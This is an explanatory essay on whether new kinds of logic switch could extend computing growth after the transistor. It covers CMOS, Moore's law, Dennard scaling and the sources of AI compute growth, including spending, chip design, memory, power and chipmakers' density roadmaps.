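# Will new kinds of switch extend the growth of computing power after the transistor?

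## What is a switch, and how did shrinking it make computing grow?

A digital computer works by setting and resetting very large numbers of switches. Each switch is a device with two distinguishable states, which a signal can set and which can in turn set other switches. The two states stand for 0 and 1, and chains of switches do arithmetic and logic on them. Early electronic computers used vacuum tubes as switches. Computers have used transistors for some sixty years, and for most of that time manufacturers kept making them smaller. Each smaller version was cheaper and faster than the last and used less energy, so computing power grew.

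While the transistor was still young, engineers began asking what might follow it. *The Future Evolution of the Computer* (Landauer, 1970) described three routes to faster machines: inventing new kinds of transistor, shrinking the existing kind, or building it from other materials. Landauer complained that nobody had pursued the new kinds with "nearly enough zest and energy". The industry mostly shrank the existing kind, because for decades shrinking improved it in every respect at once. That stopped in the mid-2000s, and the question of a replacement became pressing.

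### What a logic switch has to do

A light switch has two states, but nobody could build a computer out of light switches, because one of them cannot flip the next. Two Intel researchers, Nikonov and Young (2012), in *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking*, list five things that any candidate for a logic circuit must manage before its speed or size is worth discussing:

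- It responds non-linearly. An input that is slightly too high or too low still gives a clean 0 or 1, so noise dies out along the chain.
- It amplifies. The output carries more power than the input that set it; otherwise the signal fades after a few stages, and one switch cannot drive several others.
- Its output can drive the input of the next switch. A device that takes in a voltage and gives out a magnetisation needs a converter behind it.
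- Its output does not act back on its input.
- Together, such switches can perform NOT, AND and OR, or an equivalent set of operations from which all other logic follows.

Isolating a switch's output from its input is difficult. Landauer pointed out that a device with only two leads gives no good way to tell its input from its output, which is why logic normally uses devices with three terminals. He illustrated the principle with plumbing, where fluid pushed in through one pipe moves a piston that narrows a second pipe. Driving several switches also takes time. In the large machines of 1970, a signal took about 5 nanoseconds to pass one logic stage. Roughly a third of that was the delay of the stage itself, a third came from the extra load of the several stages it drove, and a third was travel time.

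Some well-funded rivals of the transistor failed on these requirements, not on speed. Landauer rated the Josephson junction, a superconducting device, as comparable to transistors in speed, but neither it nor the tunnel diode became a general replacement. *Component variability as a limit in digital electronics* (2008) attributes this to the fact that no two manufactured parts are quite identical. A transistor connects its output to a standard voltage that is the same throughout the machine, so small differences between parts do not accumulate. That takes high gain, and the article claims that only the attraction between positive and negative charge, used as a gate on a current, provides enough of it. This is a persuasive account of past failures, but it is a much stronger claim when applied to every possible device, and any new switch would have to prove it wrong or find a way around it.

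### The field-effect transistor and the CMOS inverter

Nearly all logic chips today use the field-effect transistor, a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls the current through a channel. The channel is a strip of silicon between two contacts, the source and the drain. A very thin insulator separates the gate from the channel. In an n-type transistor, a positive voltage on the gate pulls electrons to the silicon surface under the insulator. Once the gate voltage passes a threshold, those electrons form a conducting layer from source to drain, and the switch is on. When the gate voltage falls again, the layer disappears. A p-type transistor conducts when its gate voltage is low.

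CMOS, the standard way of building logic, pairs n-type and p-type transistors. The simplest CMOS circuit is the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. A p-type transistor sits between the output and the supply voltage, an n-type transistor sits between the output and ground, and one input wire runs to both gates. When the input is high, the n-type transistor conducts and the p-type blocks, so the output drops to ground. When the input is low, the p-type conducts and the n-type blocks, so the output rises to the full supply voltage.

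The inverter meets the requirements above. Its output connects to the supply or to ground, not to the input, so a weakened signal comes out at full strength. It has gain because, near the switching point, a small change in the input swings the output most of the way from one level to the other. The insulator under the gate keeps the output from disturbing the input. Adding two more transistors turns the inverter into a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and NAND gates alone can perform any logical operation.

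CMOS also saves power. In either resting state, one of the two transistors blocks current, so almost none flows from supply to ground, and the circuit uses energy mainly when it changes state. Older nMOS circuits used only n-type transistors and let current flow through many of them continuously. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the last large nMOS chips gave off more than 10 watts, and that a CMOS processor used about a tenth as much power as a similar nMOS one.

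### What Moore observed

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) described the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest to make, which he called the "complexity for minimum component costs". He wrote that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. This is the best-known statement about the growth of computing, but it is often misquoted as a claim that computers double in speed, or simply that the number of transistors on a chip doubles.

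A chip costs about the same to process and package however many components it carries, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But a single defect can ruin a chip, and the more components a manufacturer puts on it, the fewer working chips come out. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between. Moore recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech* that in 1962 this number was about ten, and that costs beyond it "skyrocketed because yields collapsed". By 1965 it was 50. He expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. He based these forecasts on a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

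Ten years later, the forecast had held up well, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or about 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called device and circuit cleverness, mostly wasting less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring. He expected only one more factor of four from this cleverness, so he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version of the forecast most people now know.

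People who quote Moore's law usually leave out the cost condition, which matters because manufacturers can always put more transistors on a chip than is economical. If density kept rising but the cost of each transistor stopped falling, the law as Moore wrote it would no longer hold, even though the popular version would.

### Why a smaller transistor was also a better one

Moore's papers are about how many components a chip should hold. At IBM, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the physics of shrinking the components themselves. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, they proposed dividing every dimension of a field-effect transistor, and all the voltages, by the same factor, here called k. They also multiplied the density of impurities in the silicon by k, so that the electrically depleted regions around the contacts would shrink in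 proportion.

Lowering the voltage keeps the electric field the same as the transistor shrinks. The field is the voltage divided by a distance, so dividing both by k leaves it unchanged. Electrons in the small transistor then experience the same force as in the large one and move at the same speed.

| Quantity | How it follows | Factor | For k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | the shrink itself | 1/k | 1/5 |
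| Voltage | falls with the dimensions to keep the field constant | 1/k | 1/5 |
| Current | same current per unit of width, and the width is 1/k | 1/k | 1/5 |
| Capacitance | area ÷ insulator thickness = (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) | 1/k | 1/5 |
| Delay | capacitance × voltage ÷ current | 1/k | 1/5 |
| Power per circuit | voltage × current | 1/k² | 1/25 |
| Energy per switching event | power × delay | 1/k³ | 1/125 |
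| Area per circuit | length × width | 1/k² | 1/25 |
| Power per area | power ÷ area = (1/k²) ÷ (1/k²) | 1 | 1 |

Capacitance here is the charge that a gate or wire takes up per volt, and the delay is the time that the available current needs to deliver that charge. Under this pattern, known as Dennard scaling, shrinking the circuits by a factor of five puts 25 times as many on the same chip and makes each five times as fast, yet the chip gives off no more heat than before (last row).

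Dennard and his colleagues tested the rule with k = 5. They compared a transistor that had a channel of about 5 micrometres and a gate insulator of 100 nanometres with one that had a channel of 1 micrometre and an insulator of 20 nanometres. Once they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the small device's measured curves matched those of the large one, except that electrons moved about a tenth less easily. Critchlow, who headed the IBM department where they worked, reports in *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) that Dennard remembered many in the audience laughing at the first presentation in 1972 when he said he needed a 20-nanometre insulator.

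The 1974 paper also identified two things that would not scale. One was the delay in wires. A wire that shrinks in every direction gains resistance, so a signal takes as long as before to cross it, while the transistors at either end get faster. The other was the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off, which hardly mattered for thirty years.

Manufacturers followed the rule only loosely. Their customers had a lot of equipment built for 5 volts, so chips stayed at 5 volts through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, and moving to CMOS saved enough power to offset the extra heat. From the 0.5-micrometre generation on, supply voltage did fall roughly in line with feature size. Even then chips grew hotter, because designers doubled clock frequency with each generation, well beyond what faster transistors alone would have allowed. They did this by having chips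 do less work in each clock cycle. Horowitz and colleagues estimated that power per unit area had risen by a factor of 30 since the mid-1980s.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor below its threshold is not quite off, because some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the channel. Their number falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops further below the threshold. At room temperature, a tenfold reduction takes a drop of at least 60 millivolts. Shrinking the transistor does not lower this minimum, which depends on temperature. Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that cooling the chip was the only way to scale it down too, and that cooling would upset the rest of the scaling scheme.

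Lowering the threshold voltage by 100 millivolts in a hot chip increases leakage about tenfold, according to figures in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006). The large transistor of 1974 had a threshold of about 2 volts. Designers could cut most of that from later transistors and still keep leakage negligible. For the 90-nanometre generation of the mid-2000s, Horowitz and colleagues estimated that the best threshold for a 1-volt circuit was about 0.18 volts, which left no room to lower it further. By then, leakage accounted for a substantial part of power consumption.

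Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold slows the circuit, because the current that a transistor delivers depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Lowering both keeps the speed but multiplies the leakage. Past a certain point, every further cut raises total power at a given speed, so supply voltages stopped falling at around 1 volt. In the same years, electrons began to tunnel through the gate insulator. Intel got around the tunneling in 2007 with an insulator containing hafnium, but no change of insulator removes the thermal leakage.

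Specialists expected all of this. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on a discussion forum, cites a 1995 paper in which Davari, Dennard and Shahidi explained the leakage problem and expected it to stay manageable until 2004, which is very close to what happened.

With the voltage fixed, the last row of the table no longer equals 1. Two generations of manufacturing shrink everything by about a factor of two, so four times as many circuits fit on a chip. At constant voltage, each circuit runs twice as fast but uses as much power as before. Heat per area therefore rises fourfold in two generations, and cooling cannot keep up for long. The obvious way to limit the heat was to stop raising clock speeds, which levelled off in the mid-2000s. Horowitz and colleagues noted that by 2005 designers had already stopped raising clock frequency faster than the transistors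 themselves improved. Designers instead used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, since two processors at half speed do the same work as one at full speed for less energy, provided that the work can be divided.

Transistor density kept rising after Dennard scaling ended, so the scaling cannot have been strictly necessary for it, but higher density no longer brought automatic gains in speed and energy efficiency. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, therefore slightly overstates its case. It argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard scaling, because the heat from ever more transistors would eventually have melted the chip.

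### Five meanings of "computing capacity"

While all the measures improved together, it did little harm to treat them as one. Since the mid-2000s anyone who claims that computing power is growing, or has stopped growing, has to say which of these is meant:

- Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip.
- Speed is how fast a single switch or processor works, usually given as a clock frequency.
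- Energy per operation is what one calculation costs in joules.
- Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys.
- Total installed compute is the combined capacity of all the machines in service. In AI its unit is usually the FLOP/s, one floating-point operation (a sum or product of two numbers with fractional parts) per second.

In 2006, as scaling was breaking down, Dennard and colleagues projected the gains from two more generations, from 65 to 32 nanometres, if designers lowered the voltage slightly to keep the chip's total power constant. The chip would hold four times as many processors, but each would be only about 32 per cent faster. Under the 1974 rule, each would have been twice as fast. The other figures in the table come from multiplying these.

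| Measure | Dennard scaling, k = 2 | Projection of 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | × 4 | × 4 |
| Speed of each processor | × 2 | × 1.32 |
| Energy per operation | ÷ 8 | ÷ 5.3 |
| Price-performance, if the chip costs the same | × 8 | × 5.3 |
| Price-performance, if the chip costs four times as much | × 2 | × 1.3 |
| Total installed compute | depends on how many chips people buy | depends on how many chips people buy |

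Density would have kept growing as expected, while clock speed would have nearly stopped rising. Even this projection was optimistic, because it assumed that manufacturers would bring the variation between transistors under control, and it was described as "very approximate". Energy and speed also trade off against each other, so with no gain in speed, the same two generations could have cut energy per operation about sevenfold.

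A new kind of switch would directly affect density, speed and energy per operation. It would improve price-performance only if factories could make it cheaply. Total installed compute can grow for years without better switches if buyers spend more on chips and electricity.

### What counts as a new switch

A post-transistor switch is a logic device whose state is set by something other than a gate voltage opening a channel, such as magnetisation, superconducting current or light. Nikonov and Young similarly classify devices by the physical quantity that carries the information. In an ordinary transistor, this is electric charge. In their other classes, it is an electric dipole, a magnetic dipole or the collective state of many electrons. They also mention mechanical position and light intensity.

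By this definition, a transistor with a new material or shape is not a new kind of switch, because a gate voltage still opens a channel. The channel can be made of carbon nanotubes, or of a crystal one molecule thick, and the device is still a field-effect transistor. The same is true of changes in shape. Chipmakers first wrapped the gate around three sides of the channel and then around all four. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor*, one of the next steps is to stack the n-type and p-type transistors on top of each other.

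Steep-slope transistors are hard to classify as either old or new switches. They are modified field-effect transistors that turn on over a smaller voltage range than an ordinary one, which directly addresses the leakage problem that ended Dennard scaling. In the tunnel transistor, electrons pass through an energy barrier instead of climbing over it, and the gate voltage controls how likely they are to do so. The negative-capacitance transistor has an extra layer in its gate that amplifies the applied voltage. IEEE's *Beyond CMOS* describes both as near-term extensions of CMOS, and Nikonov and Young put the tunnel transistor in the same electronic class as the ordinary one. Strictly speaking, neither is a post-transistor switch. But success with either would bring much of what people hope for from a new switch, so they belong in any comparison of candidates, as a separate category.

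Some devices count as new kinds of switch even though their names include "FET", for field-effect transistor. The spinFET has a gate and a channel like any other transistor, but its resistance also depends on the direction of a magnet at its drain, which persists when the power is off. It counts because magnetisation holds part of its state. The BisFET also counts. In this proposed device, a gate voltage makes or breaks a collective state of paired charges in two graphene sheets.

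Quantum computers are a separate question because they could offer large gains only on certain problems, such as factoring and simulating quantum systems, and would not replace switches in general-purpose computing.

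## What drives the growth of AI computing power today?

Most of the recent growth in AI computing power has come from higher spending. Better hardware has supplied roughly a quarter of the growth in training compute. Only part of that quarter comes from better transistors, and the rest comes from changes in chip design, some of which can't be repeated.

AI developers need computing power to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. They then need more to run the finished model for users. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training one model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that this research group updated on 5 November 2026, lists the main growth rates:

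| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | none given |
| Combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49× | since 2023 |

Frontier models here are the five with the most training compute at any time. Their training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

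The largest training runs have grown faster than chip sales, partly because the runs last longer and partly because the leading companies have taken a growing share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. No company can outgrow the world's stock indefinitely, because its share would eventually reach 100%.

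### How Epoch AI measures price-performance

To measure price-performance, Epoch AI takes the sales of 24 AI chips in each quarter and divides their combined performance by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

A chip's performance is its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not raise it. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is about 6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. The average gives more weight to chips that sell widely, so Nvidia's products dominate it.

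The average rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. An exponential curve fitted to all twelve quarters rises by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Using only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 per cent a year.

Price-performance improved by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from the H100 to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. The series covers only this one major change of generation, so the 49 per cent figure depends heavily on it.

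A longer record shows slower growth. For 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the family of chips from which most AI chips descend) released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that operations per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, a growth rate of 33 per cent a year. But that dataset uses speeds for 32-bit numbers, so it leaves out most of the improvements designers have made specifically for AI. It also counts each model once, however many units were sold.

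The newer series has other limits. It uses peak speeds from specification sheets, but real programs run slower, by an amount that depends on the software, the memory and the network between chips. It also prices vendors' chips differently. Nvidia's prices include its profit margin, while Google and Amazon mostly build chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices those at roughly what they cost to procure. Partly for this reason, Google's TPU v6e appears to deliver 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its margin, measured price-performance would jump without any change in technology. Export rules also affect the average. The H20, which Nvidia sold in China, offered only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and lowered the average while it sold well.

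### How much comes from money and how much from hardware

Training compute is roughly the money spent on training multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. The rates above fit this well, since 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, which is close to the observed 5.

Logarithms are a fair way to divide growth among factors that multiply. For example, if factors of 4 and 2 multiply to 8, the 4 accounts for two of the three doublings. By the same method, better hardware accounts for ln 1.49 ÷ (ln 1.49 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.40 ÷ 1.65, or 24 per cent of the growth, and spending accounts for the other 76 per cent. The uncertainty in the 49 per cent figure for hardware improvement moves the hardware share only between about 20 and 29 per cent.

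The calculation mixes periods, because the compute figure starts in 2020 and the price-performance figure in 2023. The cost figure is also uncertain. For large models published from 2016 on, Epoch AI estimated that training costs grew by 2.4× a year, with about half of the money spent on GPUs and the rest on other hardware and energy. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute has grown by 4.4× a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to spending. Cost growth of 2.4× a year would explain about 60 per cent of the growth in compute.

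Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures avoid the mismatch because they cover spending and performance for the same chips in the same quarters. Spending on the 24 chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. The computing power sold per quarter therefore rose about 40-fold. The hardware share is 25 per cent, almost the same as for training runs.

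Hardware's share of the growth is larger when spending grows more slowly. In the two years from the first quarter of 2024, after the initial rush for AI chips, spending rose 2.7-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so hardware supplied nearly half of the growth. Its share was this high partly because Blackwell arrived in those years and partly because spending growth had slowed.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

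Training compute can also be divided by physical quantities instead of money. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated the yearly growth of three:

- the number of chips in a training run: 1.69×
- the length of the run: 1.53×
- the speed of each chip: 1.41×

*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, attributes about 40 per cent of the growth to more chips, 33 per cent to longer runs and 27 per cent to faster chips. The 27 per cent is close to the hardware share above partly by coincidence. Faster chips have also cost more, so some of the gain in speed comes from higher spending. Developers also seem to be getting closer to their chips' peak speeds, by about 1.1× a year, but the data for this cover only 22 models.

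Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth. According to Epoch AI, the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020, but runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. In a simple model, chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and a run keeps the ones it started with. A developer who trains for L years before a fixed deadline therefore uses tools that are e^(−gL) times as good as those available at the deadline. The run's effective computation is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

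On current trends, training runs will reach this length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate. A halt in hardware progress would not help much, because with g = ln 3 the best length is about 11 months.

### From the P100 to the GB300

The speed of each chip is the only one of these factors that a new switch would change directly. Epoch AI compares two of Nvidia's data-centre chips, the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, or 47 per cent a year over nine years. This is close to the rate since 2023, so the recent pace is not unusual for Nvidia's leading chips.

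The 200-fold gain depends on the number format the chip uses. In Epoch AI's table of chip speeds, the rate for 32-bit numbers rises only about ninefold, from 9.3 × 10¹² operations per second on the P100 to 8 × 10¹³ on Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's processor. The rate for 16-bit numbers rises about 130-fold. Two design changes explain most of the difference.

The first is the matrix unit. Neural networks use most of their operations to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. An ordinary arithmetic unit receives an instruction, fetches a few numbers, and does one multiplication and one addition. A matrix unit multiplies two small blocks of numbers at once, so it does much more arithmetic per instruction and per number fetched. Nvidia introduced its matrix units, called tensor cores, in the V100 chip in 2017. On that chip, the ordinary units reach 3.1 × 10¹³ operations per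 second with 16-bit numbers, and the matrix units reach 1.2 × 10¹⁴, about four times as many.

The other change is in number formats. A number with more bits is more precise but needs more storage and computation, according to the notes to Epoch AI's hardware database. A 32-bit format can distinguish about four billion values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. AI developers have learned to work with less and less precision, and as a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

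Transistors account for much of the remaining gain. The P100 had about 15 billion. The V100 had 21 billion on 815 square millimetres, and Blackwell has 208 billion on a little over 1,600, according to slides that Nvidia (2024) showed at the Hot Chips conference. Blackwell Ultra also has 208 billion, with a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. These figures allow a rough breakdown of the 200-fold gain:

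| Step | Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | More and faster ordinary 16-bit units | 1.6 |
| P100 to V100 | Matrix units | 3.9 |
| V100 to GB300 | More silicon | 2 |
| V100 to GB300 | More transistors per square millimetre | 5 |
| V100 to GB300 | Extra speed in the 4-bit format | 1.5 |
| V100 to GB300 | Everything else | 2.1 |

The factors multiply to about 200. The last row is what remains after the other factors, and probably includes higher clock speeds and a larger share of the chip devoted to matrix units. From the P100 to the GB300, the number of transistors rose about 14-fold, which is half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The other half comes from using transistors better for this one kind of work. This split is only a way of accounting for the gain, since matrix units are also made of transistors.

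This table understates how much number formats have contributed. Epoch AI multiplies speed by the number of bits, so the move from 16 to 4 bits counts only where it raised speed by more than a factor of four. If we count operations instead, peak speed rose almost 800-fold, and number formats contributed a factor of six rather than 1.5. Epoch AI's figures for training compute do count operations, so the 49 per cent a year leaves out much of the gain when developers train with shorter numbers. The true hardware share of the growth in training compute may therefore be somewhat higher than a quarter.

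### Gains that can continue and gains that run out

The move to shorter numbers is nearly complete. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Halving 4 bits twice would reach the shortest possible format, 1 bit, which can hold only two values.

Designers who have no more transistors to work with can still speed up some calculations by slowing others. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has the same number of transistors as the original Blackwell but is 50% faster in the 4-bit format. Wccftech lists both chips at the same speed in the 8-bit format. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that Nvidia got the 4-bit increase by giving up speed in other formats, including 8-bit integers. Designers can make such trades only until they run out of functions that AI developers do not need.

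Adding matrix units was also a one-time step, though designers can still give them more of the chip. Designers could specialise chips further in other ways, for example by making chips that run only one type of model, but developers might stop using that type.

Chipmakers can keep adding silicon, but this does little for price-performance. Nvidia's V100 and its two successors all measured between 814 and 826 square millimetres, because manufacturing equipment can expose only about that much at once. With Blackwell, Nvidia got past this limit by joining two such dies (single pieces of silicon) so that they work as one chip. Joining more would add speed, but each die also costs money and uses power, much as a separate chip would.

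Rising transistor density improved every earlier generation of computers, and density is still rising, though more slowly. From the V100 to Blackwell, transistors per square millimetre rose fivefold in just under seven years. That is a doubling about every three years, compared with the two years Moore expected in 1975. The next section covers the manufacturers' roadmaps, which show how much longer this can continue.

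The cost condition in Moore's original law has held up less well. Between the P100 and the GB300, the number of transistors rose 14-fold and the price 5.5-fold, so a dollar bought only about 2.5 times as many transistors after nine years. This comparison understates the factories' progress, because the price also covers memory, packaging and Nvidia's margin. But for an AI company that buys finished chips, cheaper transistors explain only a small part of the 37-fold gain per dollar.

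Without the factor of four from matrix units and the 1.5 from the 4-bit format, price-performance would have risen about sixfold in those nine years, or 21 per cent a year, less than half the actual rate of 49 per cent. This is not a forecast, because future designers may find new tricks of similar value. But growth can continue at 49 per cent a year only with new design tricks or better switches.

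### Memory

A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory delivers numbers. The problem is worst when a language model writes text, which it does one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the weights in use and stored data about the conversation so far, but it does few calculations with them. At small scale, it does one or two operations per byte, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing.

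SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. When the chip serves one user, it uses each 8-bit weight it reads for one multiplication and one addition. It therefore does 6.7 × 10¹² operations per second, about 0.3 per cent of its peak of 2 × 10¹⁵. If it serves many users at once, it can apply each weight to all of them before reading the next, but it would need about 300 users in step to keep its arithmetic units busy. Even then, each conversation's stored data is useful to only one user. Memory bandwidth limits training less, because training processes very large batches of text together.

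Wing argues that the gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed widens with every generation, and that from Nvidia's A100 (2020) to its newest generation, Rubin, low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times as fast while memory became only 11 times as fast. This comparison exaggerates the gap if the number format changed between generations, since shorter numbers also take less time to read. Within one format, memory has recently kept up. From the H100 to Blackwell, 8-bit arithmetic became 2.5 times as fast, and memory speed rose 2.4 times, from 3.35 to 8 terabytes per second.

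Across the whole industry, memory may even be catching up with computing power. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an Epoch AI chart showing that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips sold has grown 4.1× a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports on a new index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6× in a year, while computing power grew 2.6×.

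Memory supply is part of the difficulty. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that comes mostly from three companies, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. Some designs, such as Groq's, instead keep data in memory on the processor itself. Groq's chips can move 150 terabytes per second, but this kind of memory takes up space that could otherwise hold arithmetic units. A faster logic switch would not help a chip limited by the speed of its memory, unless the same technology also made memory faster or placed it closer to the arithmetic units.

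### Power

A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Each generation does more computation per watt, but Epoch AI gives two conflicting rates of improvement, roughly 40 per cent a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29 per cent a year. In its own example, the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of about 32 per cent a year, which is closer to the lower rate.

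The computing power of AI chips per watt has improved about as fast as their computing power per dollar, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it did years ago, and power consumption rises in step with spending. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that, with better efficiency, this gave it about four times as much computing power each year. Measured on a logarithmic scale, more electricity accounted for nearly 80 per cent of that growth, and more efficient hardware for the rest.

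The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. The biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes, and such a site takes about two years to build. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, projects that if the trends continue, the leading system of 2030 will contain two million chips and need 9 gigawatts. If power becomes the limit before money does, computing power at a given site can grow only as fast as the energy per operation falls.

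## How much further can the transistor be taken?

Chipmakers plan to keep making transistors denser until about 2040, but much more slowly than in the past. The best-known plan is the roadmap that imec, a Belgian research centre, updated in May 2026. It covers 2026 to about 2041, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). By 2038, logic circuits would need about a third of the area they need today. At that rate, density would double every seven years, while Moore in 1975 expected it to double every two.

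### Density, memory and cost since 2010

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or node, after a length. N2 stands for 2 nanometres and A14 for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres, although these names no longer match any length on the chip. Until about 2010, a new node arrived roughly every two years and fitted about twice as many transistors into a square millimetre as the last. New nodes now arrive about every three years, with smaller refinements in between, according to *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Tom's Hardware).

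Each new node also brings a smaller gain than earlier ones did. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, says its N2 process of 2025 is about 15 per cent denser than its N3E process of 2023 for a typical mix of circuits. It promises that A14, planned for 2028, will have a little over 20 per cent more logic density than N2. Nvidia's fivefold gain from the V100 to Blackwell mostly predates this slowdown, because TSMC makes Blackwell with a refined version of a process it introduced in 2020.

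The shrinking of on-chip memory has slowed even more. Processors keep the data they need most often in static random-access memory (SRAM), which normally stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. TSMC's densest cell measured 0.027 square micrometres in its 7-nanometre process, 0.021 in its 5-nanometre process, and still 0.021 in N3E, a 3-nanometre process. Logic designers had been saving space by giving each transistor fewer parallel channels, but the transistors in a dense memory cell already had only one. The strengths of a cell's transistors must also be carefully balanced, and random differences between transistors, which grow as they shrink, can upset this balance. N2, the 2-nanometre process, improved memory density by only about a tenth.

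Specialists disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper. Intel argued in 2017 that they were, because its denser layouts more than made up for the higher cost of processing each wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut. But the 10-nanometre process central to this argument arrived years late. In 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which the cost per transistor had stayed flat since the 28-nanometre node of the early 2010s. Huawei (2026) also refers to an "erosion of cost-per-transistor benefits", though US export rules keep it from using the best factories, so it has a reason to play down what they offer.

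The two sides partly measure different things. A factory's costs fall as a process matures, but its customers pay a price that includes its profit. Press reports put TSMC's price per wafer at about $20,000 for its 3-nanometre generation and $30,000 for N2. If these are right, a customer who moves to N2 pays 50 per cent more for a wafer with 15 per cent more transistors, so each transistor costs about 30 per cent more. The new transistors are also faster and use less energy, which may well be worth the price in an AI chip. But at these prices, the cost condition in Moore's law no longer holds for buyers at the leading edge.

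### From fins to stacked transistors

A shorter transistor is harder to switch off. When the source and drain are close together, their electric fields reach into the channel and weaken the gate's control over it, so current leaks through even when the gate voltage is zero. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* explains recent changes in the transistor's shape as ways to restore the gate's control.

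In the older flat transistor, the gate covers only the top of the channel, and current can leak through the silicon further down. The FinFET, which chipmakers adopted in the 2010s, has a channel that stands up like a fin, with the gate around three sides. No part of a thin fin is far from the gate, so the transistor leaks less and works at a lower gate voltage. Chipmakers can increase the current by making fins taller or adding more of them, but there is a limit to their height, and fins too close together interfere with each other.

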